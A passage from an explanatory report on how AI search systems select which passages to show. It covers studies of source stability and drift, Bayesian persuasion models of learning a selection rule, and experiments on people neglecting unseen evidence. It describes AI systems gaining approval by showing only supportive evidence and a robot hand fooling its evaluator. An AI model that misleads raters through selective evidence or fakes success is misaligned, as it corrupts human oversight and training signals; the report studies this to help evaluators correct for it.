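| The next day, four services (Jaccard) | Schulte and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
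| Another engine, answer lists | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Germany or US, answer lists | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Grossman and colleagues reworded queries slightly by changing "what is" to "what's", spelling out an abbreviation, or adding or removing a question mark. For AI Overviews, this changed the sources more than switching between a phone and a desktop computer did. It hardly affected Gemini's sources, but those already varied so much from run to run that there was less agreement for rewording to reduce.

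Waiting a day between runs makes no measurable difference to which pages are retrieved, but waiting two months does. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an overlap of 0.18 between the sets of pages from AI Overviews, against 0.45 for ordinary Google results. They report no figure for simultaneous runs, but Grossman and colleagues measured a Jaccard overlap of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results in such runs. The comparison is rough because the studies used different queries and dates, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.66 to 0.18. Ordinary results also changed a lot, which suggests that some of the drift came from the web or Google's ranking rather than from the language model.

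Kirsten and colleagues also asked questions whose answers could be yes, no or mixed, and repeated them after five minutes and after a day. Where they could, they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, so that the model should always pick the most likely next word. Within five minutes, the answer still changed category for 9% of questions with the GPT-4o version that could choose whether to search, 15% with Gemini and 27% with Perplexity's Sonar model. After a day the figures were 10%, 15% and 28%, so the answers were almost as unstable over five minutes as over a day.

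AI Overviews, which have no temperature setting that outsiders can change, gave opposite answers five minutes apart, first that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre and then that it does. Martinez explains that a temperature of zero doesn't make a search-backed system repeatable, because it fixes the choice of words but not the index or the search results, and different results give the model different text to work from.

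### Random, context-dependent and drifting rules

It is tempting to conclude that an unstable system has no selection rule for a rater to learn. But a selection rule is a set of probabilities, so a system that picks at random has one too. Suppose a system tosses a coin before each search. On heads it uses the neutral query from the running example, and on tails it uses the slanted one. It retrieves three passages and shows them all, and all three support the claim. The rater can't see the coin, but she can average over it:

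$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^3 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.3^3 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3} \approx 1.75$$

The evaluator's probability should be 0.637, which is correct for this system even though two runs of the same question may show her entirely different pages. Because of this randomness, she needs many runs to estimate the probabilities.

Suppose instead that the system uses the slanted query for every question about health and the neutral one for everything else, with equal numbers of each. Someone who pooled all its answers would get the same 0.637, which would be wrong for every question because the right figure is 0.587 for health and 0.889 elsewhere. More observations would help only if she sorted them by context, and she would have to know which contexts matter.

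If the system used the neutral query until an update in June and the slanted one afterwards, a rater who had studied it carefully in May would put her confidence at 0.889 when it should be 0.587. Her observations were accurate in May, but the update made them out of date.

The measurements suggest that context is the hardest of these to deal with. In the answer lists, differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues coded the questions for subjectivity, language, length and several other features, which together explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. Questions with objective answers were more stable than subjective ones, but no other feature of the question's content or wording was clearly associated with stability.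 Schulte and colleagues likewise found that average overlap was above 0.8 for some questions and below 0.2 for others. These figures measure how stable the selection is, and what the AI favors may be easier to predict. Still, they give a rater little reason to assume that what she learns from one question applies to another that looks similar.

Engines can also disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity gave the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers and never mentioned Kambala. A rater who had learned ChatGPT's habits on this question would have confidently made the wrong prediction about Perplexity.

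Drift, meaning change in the system over time, is easy to confuse with randomness between runs. If the overlap between January and March is 0.2, the system may have changed, or its overlap from one run to the next may always have been 0.2. Evaluators need several runs at each date to tell which. There seems to be no drift within a few minutes, since the time between two runs of the same question had practically no correlation with how similar their answer lists were.

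### What stays the same when the pages change

A rule that is too unstable to predict at the level of pages may be quite regular at a coarser level. With the research agent that Pykälä and Kaski tested, it would be pointless to predict which web address the next report will cite. Domains are somewhat steadier. In the data from Schulte and colleagues, a few domains account for most citations, so a rater could at least learn which ones recur. One batch of queries is still a poor guide to how domains rank by citations. In Sielinski's 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6.0%, but the margins of error overlapped so much that the order could have been chance.

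The type of source looks more promising. Grossman and colleagues found that both AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than Google Search to cite government and educational institutions. *Does the Citation Matter?* found the same tendency in AI Overviews on medical questions, where commercial health publishers received more of the citations. But Xu and colleagues judged the domains that overviews cited for trending queries to be more credible than the ordinary first-page results beside them. These studies used different questions and measures, so their findings can all be right, but a rater would need to know which one applies to her question. The type of source can also change over time. Over two months, the popularity of the sites that the GPT-4o systems cited shifted by as much as 40,000 places in a ranking of the web's most visited domains, while Google's ordinary results mostly kept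 to sites of similar popularity.

Reddit Answers is the clearest example of a system whose selection varies randomly but consistently favors some posts. Goyal and colleagues wrote each query from a real Reddit post, so they knew at least one post that was relevant. The service retrieved that post for 35.7% of the queries from large communities. Although the full list of retrieved posts changed between runs, the service nearly always either found the known post on all three runs or missed it on all three. The odds of finding it rose by 24% for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the post's score, which reflects readers' votes, so popularity helped determine which relevant posts the service found.

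Stance, meaning whether a passage supports the answer, matters most for the display ratio. It could stay stable even when the passages change, if a system always finds three supporting passages but never the same three. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns answers rather than passages. On debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption, Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no. Kirsten and colleagues found that Google's ten ordinary results all took the same position on only 16% of their yes-or-no questions. Systems that search the web will therefore often have passages on more than one side to choose from, but this doesn't show which ones they choose.

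Overlap figures also can't show whether a system's selection is biased. Suppose a system has ten passages, six of which support its answer, and picks three of those six at random. Any two of its displays will overlap by 0.37 on average. Another system draws five of the same ten passages at random, regardless of their content, and its displays will overlap by 0.35 on average. Both figures fall within the range that Schulte and colleagues measured. The first system hides every opposing passage, while a rater can take the second system's displays at face value. A system that always showed the same three supporting passages would have an overlap of 1 and be just as biased as the first.

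Detecting such a bias requires comparing the passages the system chose with those it didn't. Goyal and colleagues could do this because Reddit makes whole discussions available, including the comments the service didn't quote. Within the same discussion, the service strongly favored prominent comments that replied directly to the original post, and formal, directive language over accounts of personal experience. The researchers compared comments by position, popularity, style and author, but not by whether the comments agreed with the answer. Outsiders can't make even this comparison for services that search the open web unless they have the list of retrieved pages, which usually only the company has.

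## How many checked answers it takes to learn the rule from experience

A rater who never sees the omitted passages can still record what the evidence looked like each time she finds out whether an answer was right. If half the claims are true and the system shows the best three of ten passages, as in the running example, she will eventually notice that claims shown with three supporting passages are true only about 62% of the time. She can then respond correctly to that display without knowing anything about the pool, but she has to check many answers first.

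### Learning a fixed rule by counting

Economists call the general problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender who knows the state of the world sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. For a rater, the state is whether the claim is true, the signal is the passages shown, and the action is approving or rejecting the answer. The sender's *signaling scheme* gives the probability of each signal in each state, so it combines the selection rule with whatever the search returns. In the standard model, the receiver knows the scheme. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who has to infer it.

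Their sender keeps to one scheme throughout. In each round the receiver gets a signal, acts on her current estimate, then learns the true state and adds the pair to her tally. If a signal has appeared 40 times and the claim was true in 25 of those rounds, she gives the claim a probability of 25/40 the next time she sees it. Her mistakes can cost the sender, who designed the scheme for someone who understands it. If his payoff lies between 0 and 1, his expected loss in round $k$ is at most

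$$\sum_{s} \sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu(y_s)}{d(y_s)}$$

- $p(s)$ is the probability of signal $s$.
- $y_s$ is the correct posterior after signal $s$, meaning the probability of each state.
- $\nu(y_s)$ measures how uncertain that posterior is. With two states of probability $y$ and $1-y$, it is $\sqrt{2y(1-y)}$.
- $d(y_s)$ is the distance from the posterior to the nearest decision boundary, where the receiver would be indifferent between two actions.

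The receiver picks the wrong action only if her estimate is off by at least $d$. After a signal $s$ has appeared $h$ times, her average error is at most $\nu/\sqrt{h}$, and in $k$ rounds the signal appears about $k\,p(s)$ times. The proof bounds how often she acts differently from someone who knows the scheme, so the formula applies to her mistakes as well as to the sender's loss.

For a rater who approves an answer when its claim is more likely true than false, $\nu/d$ is 0.81 at a posterior of 0.889 and 4.2 at a posterior of 0.615. The number of rounds grows with the square of $\nu/d$, so the bound requires about 27 times as many appearances of the signal with the lower posterior. Picking the best three of ten passages weakens the evidence and also makes its strength harder to learn, because it moves the correct posterior toward the rater's threshold.

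The bound is loose. For the best-three-of-ten rule, it guarantees that the evaluator departs from an informed rater's verdict at most 10% of the time only after 1,553 checked answers, while a normal approximation suggests that about 30 would be enough. The bound is more useful for showing what slows learning. If all signals are equally common and have the same $\nu/d$, the sum is proportional to $\sqrt{|S|/k}$, where $|S|$ is the number of signals, so twice as many signals require twice as many rounds to keep the sum the same.

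The need for so many rounds is specific to persuasion. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to probabilities for his own actions, and a follower learns this one distribution by watching, so every round adds to what she knows about it. A receiver in a persuasion game has to learn a joint distribution of states and signals, and a round with one signal teaches her very little about what the others mean. Probine and colleagues compared the two in a family of games with $n$ states, where the sender's best scheme uses $n$ equally common signals and puts every posterior on a decision boundary. Bringing the sender within $1/n$ of his best payoff takes at least on the order of $n^4$ rounds, while on the order of $n^3 \log n$ rounds are enough in the matching Stackelberg game.

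Researchers have also designed schemes for receivers who are still learning. In a simulated city where a planner warns visitors about incidents, the scheme designed for 100 rounds relied on two signals, while the best scheme for fully informed visitors relied on four. A sender who loses when receivers misunderstand him has a reason to choose a scheme that is easy to learn. Training on approval doesn't give an AI system this reason, because the system gains when raters overrate its evidence.

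### Where a rater is worse off

The receiver in this model learns the truth after every round, but a rater usually moves on to the next question without finding out. The answers she checks also need to be a random sample. If she checks only answers whose evidence looks thin, she will never find wrong answers with convincing passages, which are the cases she most needs to count.

The model also has a fixed list of recurring signals, but almost every passage a rater sees is new, so she has to group passages into types. If she records only how many of the three shown passages support the claim, there are four possible displays. If she sorts passages by three stances and four kinds of source, there are twelve types of passage and 364 possible displays. The expected error in estimating a distribution over $m$ categories from $n$ samples is at most proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, a standard result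 that *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) takes as a starting point. Under this bound, guaranteeing the same expected error takes 91 times as many samples for 364 displays as for four. She needs fewer samples if a few displays account for most of what she sees. Coarse types also take fewer samples to learn, but they average over differences that may matter, such as whether the support comes from a hospital or a satirical account.

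### Counting wrong answers

To estimate the display ratio, a rater needs to know how often true claims come with convincing passages and how often false claims do. The rate for false claims is harder to get, because she has to find wrong answers first. MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* gives the usual formula for the sample size at 95% confidence:

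$$n = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{E}\right)^2$$

Here $E$ is the margin of error, and 0.25 is the largest possible value of $p(1-p)$, which occurs when the rate $p$ is 0.5. For a margin of ten percentage points, $n$ is about 96. If one answer in ten is wrong, she has to check about 960 answers to find 96 wrong ones. If the rule differs across 20 contexts and she wants the rate in each, she has to check about 19,200 answers. At ten minutes per check, that takes 3,200 hours.

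| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks for one context | Checks for 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 384 | 7,680 |
| 1 in 10 | 960 | 19,200 |
| 1 in 50 | 4,800 | 96,000 |

The more accurate a system is, the longer it takes to learn what its evidence looks like when it is wrong.

A margin of ten points is good enough for some purposes. If 62% of false claims come with three supporting passages and her estimate is off by ten points, she will put the probability of the claim between 0.58 and 0.66, when it should be 0.615. If she instead wants to estimate the difference between the two rates to within ten points, the formula for equal groups in University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* gives 192 right answers and 192 wrong ones. Since she will have nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, she needs only about 107 wrong ones, which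 takes about 1,070 checks.

Instead of looking for wrong answers, the evaluator could count how often convincing answers are right, as the receiver in the model does. But if nine claims in ten are true, the share of convincing answers that are right is 0.935 when the system picks the best three of ten passages and 0.986 when it finds only three and shows them all. An estimate with a ten-point margin of error can't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't apply to harder questions, where fewer claims are true.

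A rater who already has a short list of possible rules needs far less data. Suppose she knows that the system follows one of those two rules, and three of the first five wrong answers she finds come with three supporting passages. Finding five wrong answers takes only about 50 checks, and this result favors the best-three-of-ten rule by more than 1,800 to 1. Most of the 960 checks are needed only because the rater doesn't know what kinds of rule are possible.

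More data won't correct mistakes in the checking. If she marks 5% of right answers as wrong, 43 of the 139 answers she lists as wrong will actually be right, and her estimate will settle at about 73% instead of 62%.

### How drift limits the record

Old observations are useful only if the system still behaves as it did. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, study how to estimate a distribution that changes while someone is sampling from it. Using only the latest $r$ samples gives an error of about

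$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{r}} + \Delta_r$$

where $m$ is again the number of categories and $\Delta_r$ is the furthest the distribution has moved over those samples. A longer record reduces the first term but can increase the second. If the distribution moves by at most $\delta$ per sample, the best window is about $(m/\delta^2)^{1/3}$ samples and the error is about $(m\delta)^{1/3}$, leaving out constant factors. They proved that no method can do better in the worst case.

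Suppose a rater checks 20 answers a week and finds two wrong ones. The share of wrong answers with convincing passages can change by one percentage point a week, or 0.005 per wrong answer. If she sorts the passages into two categories, convincing and unconvincing, her estimate is most accurate when she uses about the last 43 wrong answers, which take five months to collect. Her error is then about 22 percentage points. She never reaches 96 usable wrong answers, because the oldest ones go out of date as she adds new ones.

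Some kinds of change leave a long record of checked answers useful. In Mazzetto and Upfal's example, a small share of the probability is reshuffled at every step and the rest stays put, so the distribution never gets far from where it started. A system that keeps changing its pages but still favors the same kind of source might behave like this. Mazzetto and Upfal's analysis assumes gradual change, though, and retraining can change a system overnight. Mazzetto's algorithm helps when the rater doesn't know how fast the rule is changing. It tries windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more samples, and stops when the results from a longer window differ from those of a shorter one by more than chance would explain.

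A rater who averages her whole record is especially vulnerable to a change in how the system selects passages. Suppose the system finds only three passages per question and shows them all until she has seen 100 wrong answers, then starts finding ten and showing the best three. After another 100 wrong answers, the average rate in her record will be 32%, although the current rate is 62%. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that a sender can exploit this kind of learning deliberately. In its model, the sender makes no commitment, and the receiver learns from past results how to respond to each signal. If the receiver favors whichever action has had the best results so far, a sender who changes his strategy over time can sometimes do much better than he could against a receiver who knows the scheme.

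A stricter kind of learning prevents this in the long run. It requires that the receiver could not have done much better by consistently replacing any action she favored after a given signal with another action. The learning methods Lin and Chen describe treat each signal separately, so a longer list of signals slows them down too. These methods can work even if the receiver never learns the true state, but she must see how well her action turned out. A contractor whose pay doesn't depend on whether the approved answer was right gets no such feedback.

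In related models, the receiver has more information about the sender. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the sender does the learning and publicly commits to a scheme. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) drops the assumption that both sides know how likely each state is, but the receiver still sees the sender's policy.

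### What a good record can't recover

A rater who learns the rule knows how far to trust a display, but still can't see the passages the system left out. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows how much a sender can withhold from a receiver who checks his forecasts against what happened. The receiver knows nothing about the sender's strategy. She trusts his forecasts as long as they are *calibrated*, meaning that when he says 60%, the event happens about 60% of the time.

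In Jain and Perchet's example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A less helpful forecaster can announce only 60% or 40%, mixing wet and dry days in the right proportions, and still pass the test. Jain and Perchet found that if the penalty for failing is large enough, a forecaster who knows the underlying probabilities can do as well as one who commits to a scheme the receiver knows. Checking a forecaster's record therefore makes his forecasts correct on average, but he still decides how much they reveal.

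The same limit applies in the running example. When half of the claims are true, a rater who takes the best three of ten passages at face value judges 57% of claims correctly. If she has learned the rule perfectly, she judges 69% correctly, mainly because she now rejects claims with only two supporting passages. If she could see all ten passages, she would judge 84% correctly.

### Shared records

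People learn frequencies from experience fairly well under good conditions. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) had students estimate the chance that a project was a success after a positive or negative test result. The students didn't know how common successes were or how reliable the test was, but they saw the true outcome in each of 200 rounds. By the end, their average estimate after a positive result was 46%, when the correct figure was 41%, and 59% of them were within ten points of the frequencies they had observed. In another version, where students saw a table summarizing all the results so far, the average estimate was 41%. A rater would face many more kinds of signal and get much less feedback. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that without repeated feedback, many receivers are not skeptical enough about information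 that senders withhold.

Raters could get some of the same benefit from a shared table. If 100 of them divided the 19,200 checks, each would do 192. Pooling also helps against drift because the group collects more observations before the rule changes. In the earlier example, ten raters working at the same pace would have a best window of about 200 wrong answers, gathered in ten weeks. The error would fall from about 22 points to 10. Halving it again would take eight times as many raters.

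The raters would have to check different answers from the same version of the system and agree on how to classify passages. They would still need a separate record for each context. If they all consult the same unreliable reference, they will share its mistakes, and adding raters won't remove those mistakes.

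## Whether people correct for selection when they are told the rule

Telling raters the rule would spare them the hundreds or thousands of checks it takes to learn it by counting. A developer could state above each answer that the system found ten passages and is showing the three most supportive. In the running example, a rater who reads this should lower their probability from 0.889 to 0.615. In experiments where people know exactly how someone chose the evidence, they lower their estimates, but on average not by enough.

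### Showing K signals out of N

The usual model of this situation goes back to a 1981 paper by the economist Paul Milgrom. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a sender knows the true state of the world and has $N$ signals, or independent pieces of evidence about it. He can show a receiver up to $K$ of them but can't fake any. The receiver wants to estimate the state accurately, while the sender wants her estimate to be high whatever the truth is. Both know $N$ and $K$.

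If the receiver responds more favorably to better evidence, the sender should show his $K$ most favorable signals. The receiver should assume the signals she can't see are no better than the worst one she can see. If he shows fewer than $K$, she should assume the missing ones are as bad as possible. When $N$ equals $K$, the sender can hide bad signals but has no others to show instead. When $N$ is larger, he can also select, so varying $N$ and $K$ separates the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of hiding it.

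### The urn experiment

Farina and colleagues ran this model as a game with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had the same percentages in reverse. The sender saw the urn's color and $N$ balls from it, and showed the receiver up to $K$ of them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers had a better chance of winning when it was more accurate.

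$K$ was 1 or 3, and $N$ was $K$, 10 or 50, which makes six treatments. Each student took part in only one treatment and played 30 rounds in the same role with changing partners. After every round, both players saw the urn's color, all the balls the sender could have shown, the ones he showed, the guess and their earnings. The results come from the last 15 rounds, after the students had had some practice.

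If senders always show their best balls, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for the red urn:

| The receiver sees | $N = K$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 0.818 | 0.605 | 0.501 |
| Three As | 0.989 | 0.928 | 0.530 |

After a single A, the average guess was 0.82 when the sender had one ball and 0.64 when he had 50. The receivers clearly understood that an A means less when it is the best of 50, but 0.64 is still well above 0.501.

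The comparison is slightly unfair to the guessers, because not every sender consistently showed their best balls. Across all treatments, 56% of senders followed the show-the-best strategy in at least four fifths of the rounds. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead anyone. They made up 17% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of 50, and earned less than the majority who followed the strategy. Farina and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with the best possible response to what senders actually did. They graded each display by averaging its letters, and worked out how much guesses for displays with the same grade fell as the pool grew.

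| Balls shown | Pool | Fall in guesses, in points | Fall that would have been best | Average excess that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 12 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 26 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 31 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 43 | 12 |

The falls are measured from the treatments without selection, on a scale from 0 to 100. In three of the four treatments with selection, receivers corrected about two thirds as much as they should have. Even without selection, guesses were 5 to 7 points too high on average, and the largest errors, 10 to 15 points too high, came when a sender showed nothing. Receivers made mistakes of similar size about hidden and selected balls. Selection did more harm overall because senders with large pools selected nearly all the time, whereas receivers in the treatments without selection faced hidden evidence in only about a third of rounds.

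A larger pool can leave the receiver better off. When the sender shows three balls, the theory predicts that a perfect receiver's guesses will have a correlation with the urn's color of 0.69 for a pool of three, 0.84 for ten and 0.22 for 50. The best three of ten are very informative because a sender can rarely find strong evidence for the wrong urn in such a small pool. Ten balls from the yellow urn include at least three As only 7% of the time, compared with 90% for the red urn. In the running example, picking the best three of ten passages weakens the evidence, because false claims find support more often, in 30% of passages. The real receivers gained little from the pool of ten. Their guesses had a correlation with the truth of 0.59 for a pool of three, 0.62 for ten and 0.15 for 50. Someone who responded perfectly to the same senders would have reached 0.73, 0.82 and 0.39.

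### Correct reasoning from a wrong model

An average correction of two thirds could mean that everyone corrects by two thirds, or that some people correct fully and others not at all. Farina and colleagues found that the second explanation, in its simplest form, fits the pattern of errors. In their mixture model, a fixed share of receivers is sophisticated and corrects fully. The rest are naive, taking the balls they see at face value and drawing no conclusion from the ones a sender hides. If every sender had shown his best ball, an average guess of 0.64 after one A out of 50 would mean that about 44% of receivers were naive. The true share would be lower, since some senders did not show their best ball.

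A naive receiver may be good at probability. In the running example, if a rater believes that the system picks three of the ten passages at random, Bayes' rule gives her 0.889, which is the face-value reading. Her calculation is correct, but her belief about how the system picks passages is false.

The same holds for a reader who averages numbers. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study one who combines the numbers she sees with a fixed benchmark as if nobody had selected them. They show that this is what a Bayesian would do under a particular wrong model with normally distributed errors. If she starts with an estimate $m$ of precision $w_0$, and thinks each number $x_i$ is the truth plus an independent error with precision $w_i$, her new estimate is

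$$\frac{w_0 m + \sum_i w_i x_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

The formula has no term for why she sees these numbers and not others, so more careful arithmetic wouldn't help her, and more evidence can make her error worse. In the running example, a naive rater reaches 0.970 after seeing five supporting passages, but if the system picked them from a pool of 50, the right answer is almost exactly 0.5.

Changing the display can sometimes lead readers to the right answer even if they ignore selection. In Cao and Sun's example, a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while an opponent shows only 4s. If the two sides get equal space, a naive reader estimates 6.5. Now suppose both advocates have the same number of slots, one for each observation, and leave a slot empty when they withhold its observation. The high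 side fills a fifth of its slots and the low side four fifths, so the reader's average is 5. This method requires two opposed advocates, which an AI system that collects support for its own answer doesn't provide. Cao and Sun also treat complete naivety as a simplification, and say that the experiments show some skepticism, but too little.

### Why people ignore what they can't see

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports a series of experiments at the University of Bonn that tested whether people notice that evidence is missing but fail to correct for it, or never think of the missing evidence at all. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess,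 and added others only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

In one task, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. These average 130, but both missing numbers had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best answer was 110. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median answer was 110.

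Enke scored each answer by how far it had moved from the correct estimate toward the plain average of the visible numbers:

$$\chi = \frac{\text{answer} - \text{correct estimate}}{\text{visible average} - \text{correct estimate}}$$

A score of 0 means full correction and 1 means complete neglect, so the median answer of 120 scores 0.5. Across all tasks, selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 compared with the control group. The individual scores roughly fit the idea of a mixture. In the three main versions with selection, about a third of participants corrected almost fully and almost a quarter ignored the missing numbers completely. The rest scored elsewhere or answered inconsistently. Among the 53% who were consistent enough to classify reliably, 87% were at one of the two extremes.

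Several variations suggest that many people simply don't think of what is missing:

- **A reminder.** One sentence telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see cut median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30.
- **Easier sums.** Enke made the visible numbers simpler, or reduced the draws from six to two, in tasks where every missing number was a 70. Correcting for selection was exactly as hard as before, yet neglect fell by 0.2 to 0.3. People who are less busy with the numbers in front of them seem more likely to remember the others.
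- **Random omission.** When the computer left numbers out at random, people ignored them just as often. Difficulty with the logic of selection can't explain that.

Nearly 80% of participants also gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100, so most could do the calculation. Six practice tasks with feedback made no difference, perhaps because the feedback gave the true average but not the missing numbers. The reminder didn't remove the error, so some people also struggle with the logic.

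Ignoring randomly omitted numbers was a mistake in this experiment only because participants were estimating the average of all the numbers, including the missing ones. A rater who wants to know whether a claim is true can safely ignore passages that a system left out at random, but the same habit can mislead her if the system used a different selection rule.

Other experiments find too little correction. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the results of others, and the neglect was worse when those others were more sophisticated. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) compared strategic with random selection, using human and robot persuaders. The human persuaders manipulated the evidence, and decision-makers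 didn't allow for this adequately, although the manipulation could still leave them better off. That agrees with the prediction in the urn game that selection from a modest pool can be informative. Selection of this kind is also common in advertising. Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that mutual fund companies promote their best-performing funds, so an investor can see an accurate record of returns without learning how many worse funds the company left out.

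### From urns to passages

The students in the urn game had several advantages over a rater. They knew the size of the pool and the contents of both urns, and each piece of evidence was a single letter. They learned the truth after every round and had money at stake. They also had reason to be suspicious, because their opponent was a person who plainly profited from misleading them. A rater reads paragraphs of text, and Enke's results suggest that the more work the visible evidence takes, the less she will think about the evidence she isn't shown.

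Raters also have some advantages. They may know the subject, they can often open the sources, and contractors who do this work every day can get training and reminders. No experiment described here tested trained raters who were told the selection rule. Judging by the setting, the urn results look more like an upper limit than a typical case.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary users who were told nothing about selection. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five links. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer's text, and others got random links from other people's questions. Links raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the links were random. That leaves a gain of only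 about 0.13 for random links, which could be chance, given standard errors of about 0.09 on each estimate. Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random.

Participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had links. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links. Checking protects them less against selected passages, because those passages do support the answer.

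### Ranking two answers

Raters often choose between two answers instead of stating a probability, so they may only need to rank the answers correctly. Suppose an open system finds three passages and shows them all, while a selective system finds ten and shows the best three. If all the passages shown support their claims, the correct probabilities are 0.889 for the open system's claim and 0.615 for the selective system's. A naive rater would judge the two claims equally likely, but a rater who corrects even slightly for selection would prefer the open system's.

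Suppose that only two of the open system's three passages support its claim. That claim should get a probability of 0.696, which is still higher than the 0.615 that the selective system's claim should get. A naive rater gives the selective system's claim 0.889 and prefers it. A rater who makes two thirds of the correction gives it 0.706 and still narrowly prefers it. A rater has to make at least 71% of the correction to rank the two claims correctly.

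The effect on training therefore depends on whether everyone corrects partly or some people correct fully. If 60% of raters correct fully and 40% not at all, raters choose the open system in 60% of these comparisons, and the reward model learns the right preference. If every rater corrects two thirds of the way, they choose the selective system every time. Enke's participants were closer to a mixture, but only about a third of them corrected almost fully, so the majority could still favor the selective system.

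### Doing the correction for the rater

If people neglect evidence because they can't see it, a program could show them the correction on the screen. Enke's control group had this kind of help, and 80% of its members were classified as fully correct. Similarly, a rater could judge whether each passage supports the claim, and the rating tool could combine her judgments with the selection rule and show her the result, 0.615.

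Copying Enke's display exactly would lead raters to the wrong probability. In the running example, about 2.2 of the seven omitted passages support the claim on average. If the tool filled in that average, a rater would count about 5.2 supporting passages out of ten and arrive at a probability of roughly 0.72. Filling gaps with expected values works when the answer is an average, as in Enke's tasks, but not when it is a probability. The tool should show the finished calculation instead.

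The program needs the display ratio, so somebody still has to know the selection rule and how often false claims find support. Farina and colleagues discuss a related remedy, making senders condense their evidence into a standard form such as a nutrition label or a bond rating. They warn that condensing loses information and that someone has to be able to verify the result. A rater might also distrust the program's figure, or lower it again because she has heard about the selection. In an earlier experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had seen the same selected evidence, and most kept their own answers. An explained calculation might persuade them more than strangers' estimates, but Enke didn't test one.

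### Reinterpreting the ratings

Another approach changes what the developer concludes from the evaluator's ratings, without changing her beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that hovers in front of a ball. On video the hand seems to be holding the ball, so the evaluator approves. If the developer knows she believes this, he can conclude that she likes grasping, and reward real grasping from then on.

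Their theory describes an AI's behavior by a list of features that the evaluator cares about. Let $\lambda_j$ be how strongly feature $j$ is really present, $\epsilon_j$ how strongly she believes it is present, and $R_j$ how much she values it. Then

$$\text{her rating} = \sum_j \epsilon_j R_j \qquad\qquad \text{true value to her} = \sum_j \lambda_j R_j$$

The developer knows the rater's ratings and beliefs, solves for the values $R_j$, and applies them to the real features. Suppose a naive rater's score is ten times the probability she assigns to a claim being true, and she gives the best-three-of-ten display 8.89. A developer who knows that she thinks the probability is 0.889, and that the correct probability is 0.615, can record 6.15 instead.

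Her ratings may not determine all her values. Let $R'$ be any change to her values $R$ that leaves every rating the same, meaning that $\sum_j \epsilon_j R'_j = 0$ for everything she was shown. The developer can't tell $R$ from $R + R'$, and Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the effect of all such changes on the true value of the AI's behavior. In their example, an evaluator rates pieces of code and never notices that one has a security flaw. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated such flaws or loved them, so the developer could end up rewarding the flaws. Adding one piece of code in which she does spot such a flaw removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the other one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behavior can be written as a weighted sum of the beliefs she formed about the examples.

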